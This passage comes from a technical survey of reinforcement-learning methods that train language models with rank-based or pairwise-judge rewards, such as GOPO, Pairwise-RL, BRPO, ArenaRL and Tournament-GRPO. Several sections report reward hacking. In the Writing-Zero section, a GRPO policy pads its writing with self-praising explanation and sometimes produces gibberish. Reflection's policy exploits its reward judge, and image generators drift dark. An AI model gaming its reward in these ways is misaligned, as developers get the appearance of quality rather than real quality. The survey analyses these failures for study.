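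| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The individual results range from 0.46 to 0.62, and 22 of the 168 are below 0.5. GOPO was most clearly ahead on summaries with the largest model, where no result fell below 0.52. The two methods were nearly level on chat with the smallest model.

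The larger claim is that GOPO trains faster. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, for example at step 100 of 200 for the 8B model on summaries and step 250 of 500 for the 1.7B model. Its responses at those steps were about as good as the finished GRPO model's, with win rates between 0.50 and 0.53. GOPO also did better on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding commas, so the evidence for its lead doesn't come entirely from GPT-5's judgments.

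### Does the gain come from ranking?

GOPO changes the size of the advantages as well as their spacing. Choi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected squared noise in the gradient is proportional to the average squared advantage. For GRPO that average is 1, and for GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. A typical advantage is therefore about 1.31 times as large. In groups of two the average is 4, and there GOPO is simply GRPO with every advantage doubled.

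Part of the speed may come from these larger advantages. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales gradients by their recent size and would cancel much of a uniform increase. But multiplying every advantage by 1.31 would still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, as cutting β by about a quarter would. Choi and colleagues report that KL divergence rose faster under GOPO, and they link this to the larger gradients. They compared the models at equal numbers of steps rather than at equal divergence, which favours the method that moves faster. A fairer test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31, or give GRPO a smaller β and a higher learning rate.

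The size of the lead is uncertain too. The confidence intervals for the win rates cover repeated sampling from the trained models, but not repeated training. Choi and colleagues also compared GOPO only with standard GRPO. Li and colleagues improved on standard GRPO by keeping more information about the gaps, while GOPO keeps less, so a direct comparison with Dr. GRPO would be more informative.

Pronesti and colleagues independently compared GRPO and GOPO by training a seven-billion-parameter maths model with each. Both methods used groups of eight responses and scores from the same process reward model, which rates the steps of a solution. Accuracy over seven benchmarks averaged 36.4% with GRPO and 37.1% with GOPO. GOPO was ahead on six benchmarks and four points behind on the other. The 0.7-point difference could be chance, because there was only one training run per method. When the reward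 depended only on whether the answer was correct, GOPO did worse, averaging 36.0% against GRPO's 37.4%.

The paper's own method, G3PO, uses ranks differently. It puts every response with a correct answer above every response with a wrong one, and uses the process reward model only to order responses within each set. Its average accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO with the best weighted sum of the two rewards. Ranking removes the need to put the correctness check and the process reward model's score on a common scale, but if the checker misjudges an answer, that score can't offset the mistake.

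In the same runs, rank-based updates appeared larger but more even. The median gradient size was 0.27 with G3PO and 0.22 with GRPO trained on correctness alone. G3PO's gradient never exceeded twice its median, while GRPO's exceeded twice its median on 7% of steps and peaked at almost five times its median. A developer whose reward model occasionally gives extreme scores may find steadier updates useful even if ranking adds little to the final quality.

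## Scoring each response against an anchor response

GOPO discards the sizes of the score gaps, but it still relies on a reward model that scores each response on its own. A pairwise judge can replace the reward model by comparing every response to a prompt with the same anchor response. The reward is either the judge's probability that the response beats the anchor or a number for its verdict, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

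Suppose note B is the anchor for the wedding prompt, and the judge gives A a 63% chance of beating it, C 48% and D 10%. The rewards for A, C and D are then 0.63, 0.48 and 0.10. Scoring a group of eight responses takes eight comparisons, or 16 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Changing the anchor can change which response gets the higher reward when people want different things, though it never does under the Bradley-Terry model. In an earlier example, 60 of 100 labelers ranked the notes A, B, C and the other 40 ranked them B, C, A. Against anchor C, B wins every vote and A wins 60%, so B gets the higher reward. Against anchor B, A still wins 60% and B can only tie with itself, so A gets the higher reward.

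### Pairwise-RL

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance published a full version of this method in April 2025 under the name Pairwise-RL. Their judge is a language model that is given the prompt, both responses and a question about whether one response is better than the other. It outputs "yes" or "no." They trained it on 261,760 human-labeled pairs.

To reduce position bias, Xu and colleagues put every pair into the training batch in both orders. They also added a small penalty for inconsistency, the squared difference between the probability of "yes" in one order and "no" in the other. During reinforcement learning, the judge again sees both orders. With $y^*$ for the anchor, the reward is

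$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{is } y \text{ better than } y^*?) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{is } y^* \text{ better than } y?)\Big].$$

If the response is identical to the anchor, both questions are the same text, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 and the reward is exactly 0.5, no matter how biased the judge is.

On test pairs similar to the training data, the judge matched people's labels 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for an ordinary reward model. Using only one order, instead of averaging both, gave about 68%. On unfamiliar prompts, the judge matched 74.4% of labels and the reward model 70.9%, but averaging did no better than using the better single order. On RewardBench, the judge and the reward model scored about the same.

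Xu and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with standard PPO and with Pairwise-RL:

| Test | Standard PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

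Pairwise-RL credits the gains to a more accurate judge and less reward hacking, but doesn't report a measure of hacking. The comparison also mixes two changes, because Pairwise-RL's reward comes from a different model and is limited to between 0 and 1. One could separate their effects by running Preference As Reward, which uses an ordinary reward model, with the same anchors.

The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, which Xu and colleagues justify by the judge's robustness. At this value, raising a response's win probability by one percentage point multiplies its odds under the ideal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The limit on the reward therefore did little to restrain the policy, and the result depended heavily on the judge.

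### Whether the critic should see the anchor

The reward depends on the anchor, but the policy writes its response without the anchor as input. If PPO's critic doesn't get the anchor either, its predictions are poor because it has no information about the anchor's strength. Xu and colleagues worry that giving the critic the anchor would make it evaluate a different state from the one the policy acts on, which would bias the updates.

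That worry seems overstated. The developer fixes the anchor before sampling starts, so seeing it can improve the critic's predictions without biasing the gradient.

In the experiment, showing the critic the anchor also gave a smaller model better results in five of six areas, including maths (36.4 against 34.0) and coding (18.9 against 15.8). Instruction following was slightly worse, at 38.0 against 38.4. However, the critic without the anchor learned from the scores of an extra reward model trained to imitate the judge, instead of from the judge's own rewards, and Xu and colleagues blame that model's errors for the poor results. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no critic.

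### How strong the anchor should be

Xu and colleagues call the anchor the "ground truth", but in practice it came from the model that training started from. They sampled several responses to each prompt and had an ordinary reward model pick one. They then varied the number of samples:

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| One random response | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
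| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors helped until the number of candidates passed 30. Xu and colleagues attribute the later decline to the reward model, which is more likely to pick a response it overrates when it has more candidates to choose from. They also explain the surprising result that the worst of five responses made a better anchor than a random one. A random response may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so a win against it has no consistent meaning, whereas the worst of five is more consistently poor.

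A very strong anchor can also leave the policy with almost no wins to learn from. If the judge could always identify the better response, a new response from the starting model would beat the best of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 50% for one earlier response, 17% for five and 2% for 50. With the best of 50 as the anchor, 86% of groups of eight would contain no winner, and GRPO would get no learning signal from those groups if the reward recorded only wins and losses. Pairwise-RL's probabilities are less affected because a narrow loss still scores higher than a heavy one.

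All eight results are within 2.5 points of each other, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The table is therefore better evidence for choosing a fairly good anchor than for choosing the best of exactly 30.

ByteDance used the same kind of judge to train *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model that learned from both checkable problems and tasks such as creative writing and role-play. The team found that the judge made this mixed training more stable. The team suggests that ordinary reward models sometimes give extreme scores, out of proportion to the rewards from a program that checks answers, whereas the judge's probability stays between 0 and 1. The team gives no figures for the effect and doesn't specify the anchor.

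### A random member of the group as the anchor

A fixed anchor becomes easier to beat as the policy improves. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing the anchor from the policy's current responses. Its algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), is a version of GRPO developed for creative writing.

For each prompt, BRPO samples a group of responses and picks one at random as the anchor. To compare each response with the anchor, the judge writes criteria suited to the pair, then a critique, and then a score from 0 to 10 for each response. A response gets an advantage of +1 if its score is higher than the anchor's, and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes several times, the response has to win every vote to get +1. BRPO uses these advantages directly, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

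An unusually good or bad anchor gives nearly every response the same advantage. BRPO therefore skips a group if the absolute value of the sum of its advantages is more than 0.6 times the group size. For a group of 16, this keeps only groups with 4 to 12 wins. With a perfect judge, a random anchor is equally likely to have any rank, so BRPO would discard about 40% of groups.

Jia and colleagues also considered using the best response from an earlier group as the anchor, but found that it soon became too weak. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a random member of the group as the anchor but has the judge compare it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 14 comparisons for a group of eight. The anchor's own reward is its average score over all 14.

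### Do BRPO's advantages average zero?

According to Jia and colleagues, BRPO needs no normalisation because its advantages have an expected value of zero. The argument is that the response and the anchor come from the same policy, so each should win half the time. That holds if the judge always picks a winner and has no position bias. But BRPO also gives −1 for ties and split votes. If a share $t$ of comparisons is inconclusive, a response wins with probability $(1-t)/2$, and the average advantage is

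$$\frac{1-t}{2} - \frac{1+t}{2} = -t.$$

With 30% of comparisons inconclusive, the average is −0.3. A constant offset like this adds noise to the gradient without biasing it, and training pushes down more responses than it pushes up. Subtracting the group's mean would largely remove the offset.

Giving inconclusive comparisons 0 instead of −1 would also restore the zero average, but the policy would then be trained to maximise wins minus losses. BRPO's rule maximises clear wins and treats inconclusive comparisons as losses. Jia and colleagues leave open which objective is better.

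### A less accurate judge and a better policy

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base in two ways, using BRPO with their pairwise judge and GRPO with an ordinary reward model:

| Measure | Reward model with GRPO | Pairwise judge with BRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model or judge on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on everyday writing, such as text messages | 62.8% | 54.8% |
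| Policy's score on an in-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of unneeded explanation | 417 | 58 |

The judge was less accurate than the reward model, but the policy trained with the judge scored higher on the in-house test. The GRPO policy learned to add long passages explaining how well its writing met the request, and some of its responses became gibberish. Jia and colleagues therefore attribute its high WritingBench score to reward hacking. The in-house test is also imperfect because its scores come from another reward model, though they report that these scores agree well with people's judgments.

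The difference was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. BRPO scored 3.93 on the in-house evaluation and GRPO scored 3.69, while GRPO was again slightly ahead on WritingBench. People compared the two policies' responses to 166 prompts. They preferred BRPO's 28 times and GRPO's 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and rated the other 120 pairs equal. The experiments are better evidence that one GRPO run went wrong than that BRPO outperforms a successful GRPO run.

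A less accurate judge can train a better policy if its errors are harder to exploit, which accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure. If a judge assigns advantages of +1 and −1, is right 57.5% of the time, and makes random errors, the better response still gets an average advantage of 0.15, and the errors cancel out over many updates. A reward model that consistently overrates padding trains the policy to pad, even if the model is more accurate overall. Writing a critique may also help the judge notice padding, and the fixed advantages stop any single response from having an extreme effect.

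The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because the judge and the algorithm changed together. The training data also differed, with about 10,000 selected pairs for the judge and 200,000 for the reward model. Running the pairwise judge with GRPO and the reward model with BRPO would help separate the causes. In the BRPO run, each response that scores above a random anchor would get +1.

### Comparing by explicit criteria

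*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, comes closer to isolating the benefit of comparison. The judge is a general-purpose language model with no extra training. It lists the differences between a response and the anchor, writes weighted criteria based on them, and scores the response on each criterion from −2 (much worse than the anchor) to 2 (much better). The reward is the weighted average of these scores, adjusted up or down for any requirements a program can check, such as a word limit.

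Suppose a judge compares notes A and B on clarity (weight 3), warmth (weight 2) and brevity (weight 1). If the judge scores A at 0, 1 and 1, A's reward is (0 + 2 + 1)/6 = 0.5. This reward gives more detail than BRPO's +1 or −1, although the anchor is again a random member of the group.

Jia and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the same prompts with three kinds of reward:

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Criteria, one response at a time | Criteria, compared with an anchor |
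|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The last two columns use the same judging principles, so the 1.9-point difference between them is better evidence for comparison than anything in *Writing-Zero*. But most of the lead over the ordinary reward model comes from JudgeMark-v2. Without that test, the average lead falls from 2.9 points to 1.0.

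The judge compares each pair in both orders and returns "same" if its verdicts conflict. On six test sets this happened for 6% to 21% of pairs, but in training the rate started at about 30% and rose to 45% by step 70. Responses that one policy generates for the same prompt are much more alike than typical benchmark pairs, so benchmark accuracy overstates how well a judge can distinguish responses during training.

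Comparisons with a large judge also take a lot of compute. Jia and colleagues ran theirs on 128 GPUs. The comparisons took 45% of the time in each training step, and generating the responses took 33%. Their run of 149 steps took about five days.

### Probabilities, verdicts and the order of the responses

Pairwise-RL's judge answers without reasoning first, so its probability can reflect how close a comparison is. Many newer judges reason before they answer. Once the reasoning favors one response, the judge is almost certain to choose it, so its probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the two responses are nearly equal.

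According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, rewards based on the judge's probabilities were close to the maximum during training even when the policy's response was barely better than the anchor. When responses were scored separately instead, each group's scores covered only about a quarter of the available range. Reflection got better results by having the judge choose one of five levels, from strongly against the response to strongly in favour, and giving those levels rewards spaced between 0 and 1.

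The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reasons before giving a confidence score, which the developers convert into a win probability against a fixed reference. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) first trains the model on separate scores, then runs a second stage that uses only whether the response beat the reference answer.

Reflection also halved the cost of handling position bias. Whether the policy's response or the anchor comes first varies between prompts, but the order is the same for all responses to one prompt. If the judge's bias adds the same amount to every reward in the group, GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses this additive model to measure position bias. Let $q$ be the judge's real preference for the response over the anchor, $b$ its bias towards whatever comes first, and $v$ its verdict in favour of the first position. Then

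$$v_{\text{response first}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{anchor first}} = -q + b,$$

so half the difference between the two verdicts gives $q$, and half their sum gives $b$. The model fails near the ends of the scale, because bias can't raise a verdict that is already "much better". With a strongly biased judge, a fixed order can therefore hide differences between good responses. One of the three judges tested had a bias towards the first position that dominated its verdicts.

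*Writing-RL* (2025) deliberately uses the judge's position bias. The judge tends to favour the first response, so the policy's response always goes second, which makes the anchor harder to beat.

### When every response beats the anchor

A single anchor with win-or-lose verdicts can give a group at most two different rewards. If note B is the anchor, C and D both lose and get the same reward, although C is a usable note and D never declines the invitation. If the anchor is worse than all four notes, they all win, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero.

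Once the policy is well ahead of the anchor, every response in a group often wins. If each of eight responses independently has a 90% chance of beating the anchor, 43% of groups contain only wins, and at 95%, 66% do. Probabilities and graded verdicts delay the problem, but they also flatten out, as the sigmoid does with ordinary reward scores.

When Reflection used fixed anchors written by weak models, the policy was already winning almost every comparison at the start of training. Anchors from mid-sized models stopped being useful by the end, so the team moved to stronger models. It also checked the anchors' facts and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no model had produced an accurate, up-to-date answer.

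Using several anchors of different quality gives finer distinctions. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes several responses from a fixed reference policy and rewards a new response by how many of them it beats. The baseline reward was the judge's probability that the new response beats a single response from the current policy. Compared with that baseline, counting wins raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 31.4% to 35.8% with a three-billion-parameter judge, and from 35.8% to 39.4% with an eight-billion-parameter one. The gain may come from the extra comparisons, from replacing probabilities with win-or-lose verdicts, or from both.

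Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit and that 256 could be slightly worse, perhaps because many were near-duplicates. But comparing eight responses with even eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of those responses takes only 28.

The main choices compare as follows:

| Anchor | Policy's win rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer from another model | depends on that model, then rises | too easy or too hard for some prompts |
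| Best of n from the starting model | low at first, then rises | inherits the errors of the model that picked it |
| Random member of the group | always about half, not counting ties | rewards depend on a lucky or unlucky pick |
| Several fixed answers | rises more gradually on average | one comparison per response for each anchor |

An anchor chosen at random from the group never becomes outdated, but the reward curve stays flat even as the policy improves, so developers need a separate test to see progress. With a fixed anchor, they can watch the win rate. If it approaches 100%, or if many groups contain only wins, they need stronger anchors. Rewards from before and after the switch aren't comparable, and a PPO critic has to adjust to the new level.

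A rising win rate can also be a sign of reward hacking. In the first version of Reflection's training recipe, scores from a separate judge peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge that supplied its rewards. The reward judge also favoured long answers, so the team subtracted a penalty for length. The team later introduced penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

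People's priorities also changed during training. They cared most about thorough coverage when the policy was weak, and more about focus once it had improved. Reflection collected new human labels every two weeks and used them to update its judges. The separate judge predicted that the final model would have a 56.5% win rate against GLM 5.2, and its win rate in human ratings was 56.3%.

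## Ranking a group by pairwise comparisons

When one member of the group serves as the anchor, every reward depends on which member the algorithm happened to pick. Comparing every pair removes that luck, since each response becomes an anchor for all the others. The reward for response $i$ is its win rate within the group,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p(i, j),$$

where $p(i,j)$ is the judge's probability that $i$ beats $j$. If the judge only names a winner, $p(i,j)$ is 1 or 0.

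### From comparisons to advantages

Suppose the judge's probabilities for the four wedding notes match their fitted scores. A beats B 62% of the time, C 65% and D 92%, which averages 0.73. The table also covers a judge that only names winners and always picks the higher-scoring note. The advantages are the ones GRPO would compute in each case:

| Note | Win rate from probabilities | Advantage | Win rate from verdicts | Advantage |
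|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.11 | −1.67 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The probabilities lead to almost the same advantages as the fitted scores did (0.95, 0.42, 0.32 and −1.68). The verdicts produce evenly spaced win rates, as ranks would, so training now makes the rambling note C less likely. Comparing all pairs therefore changes little by itself, but it helps if the judge distinguishes responses better when it reads them side by side.

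Win rates don't solve the problem of near-ties either. The four almost identical notes from earlier have win rates between 0.497 and 0.503, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages as before. Verdicts can be worse, because if eight responses are equally good and the judge guesses, their win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19 by chance, and GRPO turns this noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders helps, because it will contradict itself on many of these pairs, and each response then gets half a win.

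A response's win rate also depends on which other responses are in the group, as in the earlier example with 100 labelers, and it can't separate responses that beat each other in a cycle.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, 8 responses (28 pairs) require 56 calls, and 16 responses (120 pairs) require 240. A group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, would require 4,032 calls for one prompt.

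### Pref-GRPO

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, made early use of all-pairs win rates to train image generators. They found that reward models gave nearly the same score to every image generated from one prompt, and that GRPO then magnified the tiny gaps by dividing by the group's standard deviation. They call the result an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. With one reward model, HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark.

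Their method generates eight images per prompt, has a pairwise judge compare every pair, and uses each image's win rate as its reward. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts. One test, UniGenBench, has 600 other prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements. GenEval is an older public benchmark:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
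| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The fourth row separates the two changes. The image with the higher UnifiedReward score won each comparison, so the rewards were ranks. This removed much of the dark drift but added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the pairwise judge, which was a different model. The conversion seems to have made training more stable, while the new judge made the images follow their prompts better. Testing whether the judge was better because it compared images would require training with the same model scoring them one at a time.

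The "illusory advantage" can't fully explain why the conversion helped, because ranks magnify near-ties too. But ranks also limit outliers. In a group of eight, the top-ranked image gets an advantage of 1.53, whereas an image with an extreme raw score can get up to 2.65. Ranking therefore reduces the influence of a single image that exploits the reward model.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9. Random errors like these do less harm than a consistent bias, such as a preference for dark images.

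The extra time was modest for images. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of 8, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. The comparisons are independent, so a server can run many at once. The judge saw each pair in only one order.

### Five tournament formats

Comparing responses takes much more computation when each one is a long report with dozens of searches behind it. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Alibaba to produce such responses when planning trips and researching questions. They first examined having a language model score each response separately. Unlike a trained reward model, a language model used as a judge may score the same text differently each time. In their example group, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses. They also argue that as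 the agent improves, its scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9, and the noise outweighs the differences between responses.

One remedy is to score each response several times and take the average. Seven scores for each of eight responses would use 56 calls, the same as comparing all pairs in both orders. Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons instead and looked for ways to make fewer of them. Their judge reads two responses in both orders and scores each one, and the response with the higher total wins. They tried five formats with groups of eight:

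| Format | How it ranks the group | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor ranking | compares every response with one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | pairs responses with equal records for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | drops a response after its second loss | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | uses anchor ranking to set the draw, then drops losers | 14 | 32.5% |
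| All pairs | compares everything | 28 | 32.9% |

The win rates are against answers from commercial models on 250 travel requests. Before reinforcement learning, the agent won 16.4%.

In the seeded knockout, the agent writes an anchor response by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge compares the seven other responses with the anchor to get a rough order. The strongest response then meets the weakest, the second strongest meets the second weakest, and so on. Responses that survive longer rank higher, and average scores break ties between those eliminated in the same round. The first-place response gets a reward of 1, the last gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them, so the advantages after GRPO's normalisation always run from 1.53 to −1.53.

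The seeding keeps good responses from eliminating each other early. In a random draw of eight responses, the best two have a 1/7 chance of meeting in the first round and a 3/7 chance of meeting before the final. If they meet before the final, the tournament ranks the second-best response too low, even with a perfect judge.

With 250 test requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain, although the saving in comparisons is not in doubt. The seeded knockout and all pairs are indistinguishable, and double elimination isn't clearly worse. Results varied more on the individual tasks, with all pairs 6.4 points ahead on route planning and 3.6 behind on searching for nearby places.

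### ArenaRL against GRPO

For the main test, the researchers raised the group size to 16, where the seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons and comparing all pairs would take 120. With the knockout, the agent's win rate on travel requests rose to 41.8%. With GRPO using separate scores, it stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning.

Some of the gain could, however, come from the extra evidence ArenaRL's judge was given. The same model judged both methods by the same criteria, but it was given only the final answer for GRPO, and the reasoning and tool calls as well for ArenaRL. A plan with an invented train time may look fine without the tool calls, which would show that the agent never searched for trains. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the test, although the test verdicts matched human verdicts 73.9% of the time.

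The results on research questions are even harder to interpret because the win rates, 64.3% for ArenaRL and 25.2% for GRPO, count only valid answers. The GRPO agent produced valid answers to 17 of the 100 questions, down from 32 before reinforcement learning, because it often ran out of space. The ArenaRL agent produced 99. Much of ArenaRL's improvement evidently came from learning to finish its answers.

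Writing tasks give a cleaner comparison because they involve no tools. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. This lead is substantial, though smaller than on travel planning.

### Repeated knockouts

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a randomly drawn tournament instead of using seeding. It shuffles the eight responses to a prompt and splits them into small sets. The judge picks the winners of each set, and each winner gets one point and moves on to the next round. The tournament runs $M$ times with new draws, and each response's points are added up across the runs.

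The method has two versions. In the first, the judge compares eight responses in pairs and keeps the winners until one is left, which takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. In the second, the judge reads four at a time and picks two, stopping when two are left, which takes three calls. The method then rescales the points to run from 0 to 1 within the group. GRPO would cancel this rescaling if the points were the only reward, but the method also adds a reward of 1 for following the required format, so the scale determines how much quality counts relative to format.

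A single knockout can underrate a good response. Suppose the draw for the wedding notes is A against B and C against D. A gets two points, C gets one, and B gets none, the same as D, which never declines the invitation. Repeating the knockout with new draws corrects this, but the average points still differ from win rates. With a perfect judge and many draws, they are 2 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.33 for C and 0 for D. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99, so only A becomes more likely, whereas all-pairs verdicts also favoured B.

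The experiments trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write research reports. These are the scores on Deep Research Bench after the second pass through the data:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| One overall score per response, GRPO | 32.1 |
| A score for each criterion, GRPO | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion, GDPO | 50.7 |
| All-pairs win rate | 50.6 |
| Knockout in pairs, M = 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0, 53.8 |
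| Two winners from each four, M = 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 53.1, 53.6, 46.0, 50.3, 55.1 |

GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalises each criterion's score separately before combining the scores. It performed as well as comparing all pairs, which suggests that some of the problems with separate scores come from how GRPO combines them.

The best tournament setting scored 55.09 against 50.71 for GDPO, but it was the best of ten settings, compared with a single run of each alternative. The ten settings average 51.8, about a point above GDPO, and four score below it. More repeats should give a more accurate ranking, but the scores rise and fall as $M$ increases. Among the pair knockouts, three repeats gave the best model after the first pass (52.3) and the worst after the second. Each result comes from one training run, so much of this could be chance.

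Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and these tests, so Yang and colleagues had another model rejudge models saved after the first pass. Models trained with tournaments scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for GDPO, so their lead is not due only to the training judge's preferences. The rejudging didn't include the model that scored 55.09. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, the best tournament scored 52.5 and all pairs scored 51.7, but the other three tournaments scored slightly below all pairs.

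Tournaments reduce training time by less than the drop in calls suggests. The first pass of training took 88.6 hours when all pairs were compared, which needs 28 calls per prompt, and 67.8 hours with three pairwise knockouts, which need 21. A single knockout needs only seven calls but still took 59.7 hours, while scoring each report separately took 11.5 hours on average. One reason may be that each round has to wait for the previous one. Each call also has to process at least two long reports.

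### Other ways to make fewer comparisons

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare each response only with its neighbours. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one with the next, including the last with the first. A group of $N$ responses needs $N$ comparisons, and each response takes part in two.

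Luck matters more when each response has only two opponents. If the wedding notes sit in the order A, B, C, D and the judge only names winners, A wins twice, B and C win once each, and D never wins. In the order A, D, B, C, both A and B win twice, while C loses twice and gets the same reward as D. NVIDIA's judge lessens the problem by rating each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then ranking the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, so a narrow loss needn't count the same as a heavy one.

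*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a later NVIDIA report, returned to comparing all pairs "to ensure the training signals are of high quality". It combines the judge's scores in the same way, but doesn't report how much the extra comparisons helped. Both projects also adjust the rewards for length, because responses quickly grew longer under the judge's rewards alone. The adjustment averages zero within each group, and only high-quality responses get the bonus for being concise.

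*SERL* (2025) has the policy judge its own responses and deals with length by counting only comparisons between responses of similar length. It also trains the policy as a judge, rewarding each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking of the group. This reward encourages consistency but not necessarily accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the more formal response would be perfectly consistent.

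A judge can also read the whole group at once. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes a written principle, such as "favour concise answers", and scores and ranks all the responses in one call. Training penalised the model more for misordering two responses of very different quality than for swapping two similar ones. This approach takes far less compute than comparing pairs, but the judge has to consider eight responses together, and a response's score can still depend on the others in the group.

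Other methods make more comparisons to get more detail. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates a separate win rate for each criterion, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. It introduces the criteria one at a time. The newest gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

### What win rates can't show

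Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the win rates in a group always average 0.5, and the reward curve stays as flat as it does with an anchor drawn from the group. Yang and colleagues therefore used training rewards only to check that the calculation was working and measured progress with a separate benchmark.

Pairwise comparisons produce winners even when every response in the group is bad. If the policy is asked to decline an invitation and writes eight notes that all fail to do so, the best of them can get the same advantage as the best of eight excellent notes. GRPO has this problem with ordinary scores too, but a developer can look at those scores before GRPO subtracts their mean. Even if the scores have no fixed zero, a drop in their average on the same prompts can reveal that responses are getting worse, which win rates within the group can't show.

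Developers can recover some of this information by regularly comparing a sample of responses with fixed anchors. They can also add a reward that doesn't depend on the group, such as a yes-or-no check that the note actually declines. *Tournament-GRPO*'s format reward is one such check.

Comparisons also don't record why one response won. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a judge marks each response against a list of requirements, one can use the marks to work out which response is better. But knowing only that A beat B doesn't reveal which requirements either one met.

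### Training a single-response judge on pairs

These limits, and the compute that pairwise comparisons require, are reasons to keep scoring responses one at a time. A Bradley-Terry reward model does that, but it outputs only a number, with no reasoning. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses preference pairs to train a language model that reads one response, writes a critique and then gives a score.

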